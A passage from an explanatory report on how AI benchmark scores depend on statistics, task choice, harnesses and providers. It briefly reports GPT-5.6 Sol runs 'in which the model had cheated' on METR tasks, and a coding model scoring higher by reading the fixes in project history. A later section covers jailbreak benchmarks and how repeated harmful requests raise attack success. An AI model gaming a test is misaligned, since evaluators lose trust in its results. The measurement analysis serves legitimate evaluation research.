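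Losses scattered across a benchmark may matter little to someone with a broad mix of tasks, but they matter more if the affected questions share a condition. On IFBench, much of the loss came from exact formatting. The benchmark has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that tolerates small deviations in format. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. Out of 15,000 answers, the number that failed only because of their format rose from 771 to 1,352. A company that uses software to read the model's output could experience a real decline that a person reading the same answers might not notice.

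The gain on SuperGPQA also varied with the labelled difficulty of the questions. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on questions labelled easy, 2.7 on those labelled middle and 0.1 on those labelled hard. The labels are an imperfect measure of difficulty, since all three models did better on the middle questions than on the easy ones. Even so, the overall gain of 3.8 points is a poor guide to the change on hard questions.

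Smaller studies contain more extreme cases. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a 26-item physics test about graphs. Average accuracy rose from 43% to 84%, and GPT-5 answered 15 items correctly every time. But accuracy on one item fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs among the answer choices. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports scores for nine dimensions of conversational behaviour. With GPT-5, the overall score fell by 0.32 points, while the score for restraint in giving advice fell by 2.44. That result comes from only 30 scenarios, and GPT-5.4 later recovered most of the loss.

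### The case for a single score

Results on individual items can rise and fall even though models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Statistical methods from educational testing can measure how much of the variation in scores a single ability would explain.

#### Item response models

These methods start from a response matrix, which AIMS Lab at Stanford describes as a table with one row per system and one column per item. Each cell contains the system's mark on that item. An item response model explains the marks through properties of both the systems and the items. In a common version, each system has an ability, and each item has a difficulty and a discrimination. The chance of a correct answer follows the formula of the Epoch Capabilities Index, applied to single items instead of whole benchmarks, with discrimination corresponding to the slope.

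Ai2, a non-profit research institute, explains that items fewer models answer correctly tend to be more difficult, and that items discriminate better when strong models answer them correctly much more often than weak models do. A program searches for the model abilities, item difficulties and item discriminations that make the observed marks most probable.

Benchmark results can expose faulty questions. *Position* shows three MMLU questions on which models' success correlated with their scores on the remaining questions at 0.84, −0.07 and −0.45. The first question separates stronger models from weaker ones well, and the second hardly does. On the third, models with better overall scores tended to do worse, which can indicate a wrong answer key.

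The simple version also predicts that, if every discrimination is positive, a model with higher ability has a better chance of success on every item. Xu and Wu found a mixture of reliable rises and falls between GPT versions, which contradicts that prediction. One ability therefore can't fully describe the changes between those versions, though it may still summarise results well when the models differ more in strength.

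#### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between scores. A correlation is 1 if the scores on two benchmarks rise together in a straight line across models, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could produce the observed correlations. In the closely related method of principal components, if k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first dimension accounts for a share of the total variation equal to

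(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, one dimension accounts for 73% of the variance in standardized scores, and each of the other nine accounts for 3%. If the benchmarks form two groups of five that correlate at 0.7 within each group and at 0 between them, two dimensions account for 38% each, and a single score would mix two unrelated abilities.

Correlations between real benchmark scores can be high for several reasons. Most benchmarks require a model to understand written instructions and to reason, and more training or a larger model tends to improve performance on many tasks. Correlations are also higher in a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models than in one with only a handful of leading models.

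Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied factor analysis to the results of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They found that the benchmarks are more strongly related than current reporting assumes, which supports summarising them together. But they also found local dependence, meaning that results on some items are related beyond what the models' abilities explain. For instance, models may tend to get two questions built from the same template both right or both wrong. When this happens, a large benchmark provides less independent evidence than its number of questions suggests.

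#### What a common scale makes possible

Because the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes one main dimension of capability, Epoch AI can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A model whose only result is 72% on ARC-AGI receives a capability of about 150, which the formula converts to an expected score of 59% on WeirdML. A plain average could not compare this model with one tested only on WeirdML.

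The assumption also lets Epoch extend the scale when leading models reach nearly 100% on an old benchmark. Epoch can add a harder benchmark and estimate its difficulty from models that have results on both. It also has to estimate only one capability value per model, which helps when most models have results on only a few of the 41 benchmarks. However, a model with an unusual profile, such as one trained mainly for coding, gets a value that depends on which benchmarks it happened to be tested on. In its own analysis, Epoch found signs of a second dimension besides general capability, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out.

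Strong correlations between scores on different tasks support a ranking of models, but they don't show that any one model performs equally well across those tasks. Suppose three models score 90%, 92% and 94% on short tasks and 20%, 30% and 40% on long ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, one dimension explains all the variation, and the models rank in the same order for every mix of tasks. Yet the best model fails 60% of the long tasks, and its average of 67% on an equal mix is far from its score on either kind. The average is enough to pick the best of the three, but a buyer who needs a certain success rate on long tasks needs to see the score for those tasks separately.

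### Safety and reasoning as separate dimensions

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is a multidimensional item response model. It estimates several abilities for each AI model, instead of assuming a single one, and how much each question depends on each ability. Ai2 fitted it to results from 100 open models on 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks are meant to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety, but Ai2 didn't give BenchMIRT this information. The analysis produced two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 identified as reasoning and safety, and both appeared again each time Ai2 repeated it.

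The table shows how strongly selected benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. It omits the signs of the correlations because the direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Reasoning dimension | Safety dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | Safety | 0.16 | 0.84 |
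| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation between models that a straight-line relation accounts for. By this measure, the reasoning dimension accounts for 94% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores and 45% in MuSR scores. It accounts for an average of 66% across the six reasoning benchmarks, but only 10% across the eight safety benchmarks other than BBQ and WMDP. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because Ai2 estimated the dimensions from the same results. Still, they suggest that one number can summarise the reasoning benchmarks fairly well, but that a single number for reasoning and safety together would hide most of the differences in safety.

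BBQ and WMDP are exceptions for different reasons. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, but its questions also require the model to keep track of people and evidence in a short passage, so a low score may reflect weak reasoning. This agrees with the correlations Desai and colleagues found for BBQ. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Ai2 gives models better scores for lacking that knowledge. Models with stronger reasoning therefore tend to have worse WMDP scores.

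Ren and co-authors had already reported in 2024 that some safety benchmarks largely track general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. BenchMIRT refined this finding. Tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) mostly measured something other than reasoning. It also found that prompts within a single benchmark can measure different things. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text depended much less on the safety dimension than its other harmful requests did. In WildJailbreak, the 250 harmless prompts out of 2,250, which test for excessive refusals, leaned towards reasoning.

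Safety may have more than one dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compares the dimensions in HarmBench results with those in random data of the same size and pass rates. Several HarmBench dimensions were stronger than those in the random data, so a single factor can't fully explain the results, but the analysis doesn't identify what the others measure. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that agreement between safety benchmarks is a poor test of their validity, because they cover different harms rather than one common ability. Yet the results contain much redundancy. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses data from 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions testing compliance with harmful requests, excessive refusal and truthfulness, and finds that 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance.

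Whether it helps to use several dimensions depends on the purpose. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out results on individual questions, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model does as well on each question as its average on the benchmark. But when Ai2 used both methods to rank models on unseen questions, the average did slightly better. Ai2 cautions that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier and that another set of benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

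### An index with changing contents

Scores on a composite index change when its publisher revises the benchmarks or their weights. The Artificial Analysis index went through several versions in 2026. The publisher designed version 4.0 to be harder than the previous version, and VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on it. By June, the leading models had passed 60.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its index on 16 June. The update replaced three tests with harder versions, removed IFBench and gave half of the total weight to three agentic tests, in which models carry out tasks over many steps. MEO Advisors had listed the index values nine days earlier, so they can be compared with the new ones.

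| Model | Index on 7 June | Version 4.1 on 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

The top two kept their order and lost about 5 points each. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 11, so GPT-5.5's lead over it grew from 3 points to 9. MiMo-V2.5-Pro went from 2 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2 points behind. Some of these differences may come from the models' settings, which the two lists don't always specify, but every model's score fell, as it would if the tests were harder.

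Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from its index because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well enough. In Xu and Wu's results from July and August, scores on 13.3% of IFBench's prompts fell reliably with the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to Sol. These declines would no longer affect the index.

Later revisions changed the grading as well as the tests. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis updated its grader models in version 4.1.1, which raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely the same. According to a company post reproduced by The Code, version 4.3 raised the weight of tests with secret tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

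By version 5.0.1, none of the June tests remained in its original form. Four had successors, with a combined weight of 45%, and the other 55% went to tests that version 4.1 didn't include. GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight in June at 20%, no longer counted. AA-Briefcase, in which models complete linked tasks from projects that last several weeks, replaced it as the main test of office work. The index calculates a model's share of the available points on this test as (rating − 500) / 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so an extra 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis fixes the ends of this scale and freezes a model's rating when it joins the index, so adding a model doesn't change the values of older ones.

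Such revisions keep the index useful for comparing current models. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, points out that people know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. However, values from different versions of the index aren't comparable. A fall from 61 to 56 could look like a decline in Claude Opus 4.8, although only the index had changed. Epoch's index can accommodate a harder benchmark by assigning it a higher estimated difficulty, but only to the extent that the old and new benchmarks measure the same ability.

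## Experiments that vary the task or the test set-up

In an experiment, unlike a re-analysis, researchers can vary a condition of their choice and keep the rest as constant as possible. The best-known measurements of this kind concern task length, and most come from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

### Success as a function of task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon and used 50% as its main success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

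METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent (a model that acts over many steps). The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours. METR then runs the model six times on every task, and a program usually marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the marks:

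ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the odds fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p = 50%, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p = 80%. Both horizons measure human time, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

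On the original set of 170 tasks, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Two points are enough to reconstruct a curve of this form. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, and the logarithms of these odds are 0 and 1.386. The two lengths are log₂(289 / 27) = 3.42 doublings apart, which gives

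β = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405

α = 0.405 × log₂ 289 = 3.31

Each doubling of the task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. The reconstructed curve has these values:

| Time a skilled human needs | Reconstructed success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

This model would score about 70% on a test with equal numbers of 1-minute and 8-hour tasks, and about 91% on a test with nine 1-minute tasks for every 8-hour task. Its success rate on 8-hour tasks is 43% in both cases.

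These figures are reconstructed from two published points, and the curve is uncertain for long tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the slope stays the same, the ends of that interval correspond to success rates of 30% and 64% on 8-hour tasks, but 94% and 98% on 1-minute tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published horizons.

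The logistic formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which they fitted to the data and did not allow to fall as t rose. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for the AI systems, although some took humans fifteen times as long as others.

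A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight-line version on all twelve of their measures, mainly because they gave better estimates for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reconstructed curve is most likely to have the wrong shape between 2 and 30 minutes.

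Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of the success rate at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. These plots show how the success rate varies with task length, while the 50% horizon gives only the length at which the success rate is 50%.

METR's measurements also aren't a strict experiment on length, because METR compared different tasks rather than making one task longer. Its long tasks differ from its short ones in other ways, so the curve can't separate the effect of length from the effects of those differences.

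### What a time horizon averages over

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can mean that the model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The real pattern is somewhere in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

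This pattern limits what a user can gain by trying again. The pass@5 of about 97% for a model with a 50% success rate assumes an independent 50% chance on every task. If GPT-5 never solves a third of the tasks, no number of attempts can raise the share it solves above two thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. If the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, and the runs were independent, all of a system's runs on a task would have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but the actual share was 83%. Something about the tasks other than how long they take humans strongly affects whether a given system can do them.

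#### Kinds of work

Time horizons vary with the subject matter of the tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, although much of the data was less robust than METR's own. Horizons grew exponentially in these domains too, but their absolute values differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

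Suppose a model had Claude Opus 4.5's reconstructed curve in software, and a curve in another field with the same slope but a horizon 100 times shorter. It would complete 71% of one-hour tasks in software but only about 14% in the other field. An average of the two horizons would not describe the model's performance in either field.

In some fields, task length hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's results on understanding videos, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated, and to a 2026 study by Mertens and co-authors, which found that length had little predictive value across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon has little meaning in such fields because the success rate doesn't fall steadily as tasks get longer.

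Real work also tends to be messier than test tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human testers know the project about as well as a new employee would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an automatic test. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a day's work by someone who knows the project well.

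#### Scoring and the choice of tasks

In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower if these runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. The two higher estimates are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with this task set unreliable.

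Changes to the tasks have smaller effects. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and switched to a different harness. It attributes most of the changes in results to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
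| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Progress looks faster with the expanded task set because the older model's horizon fell and the newer models' horizons rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how such uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling times changed by less than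 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves every horizon by that factor without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether the error was larger for long tasks than for short ones, which would change the trend. This could happen if, for example, METR had hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks.

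Short tasks reveal little about models that solve nearly all of them, so the estimates have become less precise as models have improved. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's newest evidence on public models is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

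Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can more easily train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics. Whether a program can check the answer is therefore a separate condition from task length, and a plot of success against length can't show its effect if nearly every task is checked automatically.

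### Rarity and input length

Longer tasks tend to differ from shorter ones in many other ways. The effect of rare content is easier to isolate, because researchers can ask a model to carry out the same procedure on common and uncommon content.

One task in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one. McCoy and colleagues had predicted such a difference because language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text.

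How common a procedure is also affects performance. GPT-4 handled a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, better than less common shifts. A test that used only ordinary sentences and the 13-place shift would have overestimated the model's general ability to decode such ciphers.

In a 2024 follow-up study, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. Reasoning reduced the effect of rarity but didn't remove it. Accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and o1 used more reasoning on improbable content. Both models are now several generations old, so these percentages don't show how large the effect is in current systems.

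The length of a task's input is different from the time the task takes a human. METR does not count searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts as a long task, because many people or copies of a model could divide the text and search it in parallel. But a model can fail because an input is long, even when the question about it is simple.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do worse on longer inputs only because they fail to find the relevant passage. They gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and lengthened the inputs with irrelevant material while keeping each problem and the evidence needed to solve it the same. Even when a model could retrieve all the relevant evidence, its performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the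 inputs were well within the lengths that the models' developers claimed to support.

Du and colleagues then controlled for other possible causes. Performance still fell when they replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, which contains little to distract a model. It also fell when they masked the extra material, so that the model could process only the relevant part, and when they moved the evidence to just before the question. Distraction and poor search are therefore unlikely to fully explain the drop, which leaves the length itself as a cause.

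A model may therefore perform well only on inputs much shorter than the maximum length its developer states. Du and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to ask the model to repeat the relevant evidence before solving the problem. This turns a long-input task into a short-input one. Adding the instruction to the prompt raised GPT-4o's results on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, by up to 4%.

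### Prompts, harnesses and providers

A test's set-up includes everything between the stored questions and the published score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how Epoch AI varied parts of the set-up while keeping the model the same.

The smallest differences came from prompts and sampling settings. Epoch compared popular software libraries for running benchmarks and found that they phrase GPQA-Diamond questions differently. The libraries also use different settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. One sets it to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1. One model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

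The choice of harness had a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real software bugs. Switching between three harnesses changed the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The widest differences in scores came from changing the provider, the company that runs an open model for customers. Epoch tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers. The model scored around 80% with some, including Together and Fireworks, and below 40% with Mancer and AtlasCloud. The causes included empty or truncated answers, lower output limits than advertised, and settings that the provider transmitted incorrectly. Providers tended to serve newer models worse than established ones, so tests in the first days after a release are especially prone to these problems.

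METR found smaller effects when it changed the harness. It ran five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria, its own older software, and Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria | 50% horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
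| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and every difference is small compared with the confidence intervals. Only GPT-4o and o3 had task scores that differed significantly, and both did better in Vivaria. So two well-maintained harnesses can lead to much the same conclusions, at least about models that are far apart in ability.

#### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

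In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined every stage of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in total. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four specialised cybersecurity models. They describe a score as the result of five stages: building the dataset, writing the prompt, generating the output, extracting and marking the answer, and combining the marks. Across these stages they found 15 recurring faults that could change a score even when the model stayed the same.

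The RedSage-Bench benchmark stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning contains a line break, so its output was cut off before it answered. Letting the model finish, with enough room for its reasoning, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

Berriche and colleagues could isolate some other effects exactly by marking the same stored outputs in two ways. In these comparisons the model's text is identical, and only the program that reads it differs. For the remaining effects they had to generate new outputs with a changed setting. The largest effects are far from typical:

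| Choice in the set-up | Models affected | Largest effect (points) | Median effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for extracting the answer | 8 of 10 | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Probabilities or written answers as the basis for marks | 8 of 10 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Mode of prompting | 10 of 10 | 40 | 7 |
| Different metrics across tasks | 10 of 10 | 70 | 33.5 |

Changing the extraction rule shifted a typical affected model's score by about 1 point, but it shifted one model's score by almost 80. The extreme changes come from a bad match between a model and a rule, and readers could detect many of these failures if evaluators published the share of outputs that the program couldn't read. Changing the metric, by contrast, had a large effect even at the median.

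How an evaluator treats unreadable answers can greatly change a score. Suppose a scoring program can read only 50 of a model's 100 answers, and 40 of those are correct. The score is 40% if the evaluator counts the unreadable answers as wrong and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. Neither score shows how many of the unreadable answers were correct.

To see how much evaluation settings affect comparisons between models, Berriche and colleagues built a harness that standardises nine of them and leaves the questions and correct answers unchanged. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Each model had eight benchmarks on which it could move that far, so the result is weaker than it may seem.

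The benchmarks also largely agreed. One dimension accounted for 95.25% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. Some of that agreement probably comes from the wide range of models, which includes some with only 8 billion parameters. But in two pairs of tasks with similar content, the models ranked quite differently from one task to the other. Berriche and colleagues trace the disagreement mostly to marking rules, such as whether a partly correct answer earns any credit and whether the scoring program accepts another name for the same group of hackers.

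#### When the set-up reverses a ranking

The test set-up can also determine which training data a developer chooses. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six Norwegian language models with 2 billion parameters each. The models had the same architecture and training procedure and differed only in their training text. Developers train small models like these to decide which text to use for a large one.

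In the first set-up, each model rated the full text of each possible answer without being shown the alternatives, and the score was its accuracy. In the second, it was given a list of answers labelled with letters, and the score was the probability it gave to the correct letter. The set-ups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the results. The two rankings of the six models were largely the reverse of each other. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was −0.6. If there were no ties, the rankings put 3 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order and 12 in opposite orders. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 collection came first in one ranking and last in the other.

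Because the set-ups differed in five ways at once, the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the reversal. Qian and colleagues therefore tested many combinations of settings with 26 small models in four languages. They looked for set-ups in which scores rise as training continues, differ clearly from guessing and rank the models consistently across stages of training. Using several prompts and giving five solved examples consistently helped. The best question format depended on model size. Smaller models gave clearer results when they rated full answers, while lettered choices became more competitive for models with at least 7 billion parameters. A single standard format could therefore measure one size of model better than another.

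### Which question the set-up answers

One common view is that the set-up is a nuisance, and evaluators should standardise it so that differences in scores reflect the models. This makes sense when the question is which model does better with everything else equal. Another common view is that the set-up is part of the system people use, so a score that leaves it out doesn't describe any product they can buy. This view is more useful for judging how well a particular combination of model, software and provider will work.

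The GLM-4.6 results can be used to assess either the model or the providers that serve it. A researcher comparing GLM-4.6 with another model should exclude the providers on which it scored below 40%, because truncated answers and wrong settings don't reflect the model's ability. A company that has a contract with one of those providers needs that provider's score.

Standardising the set-up is harmless if every model gains or loses the same amount from a change. For two models A and B and two harnesses, an evaluator can check this by calculating

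(A's score − B's score in harness 1) − (A's score − B's score in harness 2)

If the result is zero, A's lead is the same in both harnesses. Otherwise the size of the lead depends on the harness, and if the lead changes sign, so does which model is better. In Epoch's results on SWE-bench Verified, the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking was not the same in all three harnesses. If it had been, both models' scores would have varied by the same amount, but one varied by 11 points and the other by 15. The gap must therefore have differed by at least 4 points between some pair of harnesses.

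The effect of the harness on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended on the reasoning effort. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from runs that differed in both. With the effort held constant, the Provider Adapter harness raised the score by 35.9 percentage points at the maximum setting and by 80.5 points at the low one. Readers therefore can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed number of points.

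The Standard harness gives every model the same help, but that help may suit some models better than others, as METR's results for GPT-4o and o3 suggest. The Provider Adapter score doesn't show how close another model could come to the same result with equally good software, and it is a poor guide for a customer who plans to use a different harness.

METR takes a third approach because it wants to know how capable a model could be, which matters for judging risks. It tries harnesses on a small set of development tasks, chooses one that suits the model and fixes faults that would cause spurious failures. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set. Keeping the two sets apart prevents METR from tuning the harness to the tasks that determine the score. The result is still a lower bound in one respect, since someone may later find a better harness.

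A test set-up can be faulty even when it counts as part of the system. No useful product would cut off Qwen3.6's answer at the first line break of its reasoning, so the uncorrected RedSage-Bench score can't be used to answer either question. The Decoder describes an inflated score with the same problem. The coding model IQuest-Coder scored higher on SWE-bench than much larger competitors, apparently because the test environment contained the later history of each software project, including the repairs, where the model could read the solutions. A programmer with a new fault to repair has no such history, so the score overstated how well the model would perform with any harness in ordinary use.

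The same setting can also be a fault in one test and a legitimate requirement in another. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test whether a model follows a prescribed format, so their harness accepts correct answers in the wrong format. IFBench does test exact formatting, and a harness that accepted wrongly formatted answers would have hidden most of the decline that Xu and Wu measured between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Berriche and colleagues accept that several of their choices have defensible alternatives, including how to extract answers and whether to give partial credit, and they offer their harness as a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator.

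## Experiments that vary the conditions of a safety test

A safety test requires choices that a test of ability may not. The evaluator decides how many times to repeat a harmful request, whether to send harmless requests for comparison, and which of a product's safeguards to leave on. These choices can change the published rate by tens of percentage points for the same model.

### Repeated attempts

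Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k answers are harmless. With p = 1%, the chance of a harmful answer is 1% for one attempt and 63% for 100.

The formula applies to a single request with a fixed p, and it can be badly wrong when p is an average over different requests. Suppose a test has ten types of request, and the model never gives a harmful answer to nine of them but does so 10% of the time on the tenth. In 100 attempts at each type, the model is almost certain to fail at least once on the tenth (99.997%) and will never fail on the others, so it fails on about 10% of the types. Putting the mean failure rate of 1% into the formula gives a prediction of 63%.

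The error arises because the formula is concave in p, so its curve flattens as p rises. With 100 attempts, raising p from 0 to 1% adds 63 percentage points to the chance of a failure, but raising it from 1% to 10% adds only 37. Many more types therefore fail when risk is spread evenly over ten types than when the same total risk is concentrated in one. Jensen's inequality implies that the prediction from the mean is never below the true share, and the two are equal only if k is 1 or every type has the same p.

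Evaluators also can't infer a rate per attempt from a result at 100 attempts. The last two columns of this table describe invented systems with the same result at 100 attempts.

| Attempts per type | Prediction from a mean of 1% | Types that fail: one at 10%, nine at 0% | Types that fail: all ten at 0.105% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
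| 1,000 | 100.0% | 10.0% | 65.1% |

The system with one weak type gets no worse after 100 attempts, while the other fails on most types by 1,000. Plotting the results against the number of attempts shows this difference. Even the true figure of 10% can mislead, because an attacker who wants what the weak type covers will almost certainly get it within 100 attempts.

The attempts may also not be independent. If a model always answers a request the same way, an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the next attempt, in which case the formula underestimates the risk.

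### Measured attack success rates

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without any jailbreak. They collected 100 answers to each of 50 requests from Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They kept the wording of each request the same and used the default temperature of the software that ran the model. A request counted as successful if at least one of its 100 answers passed the grader.

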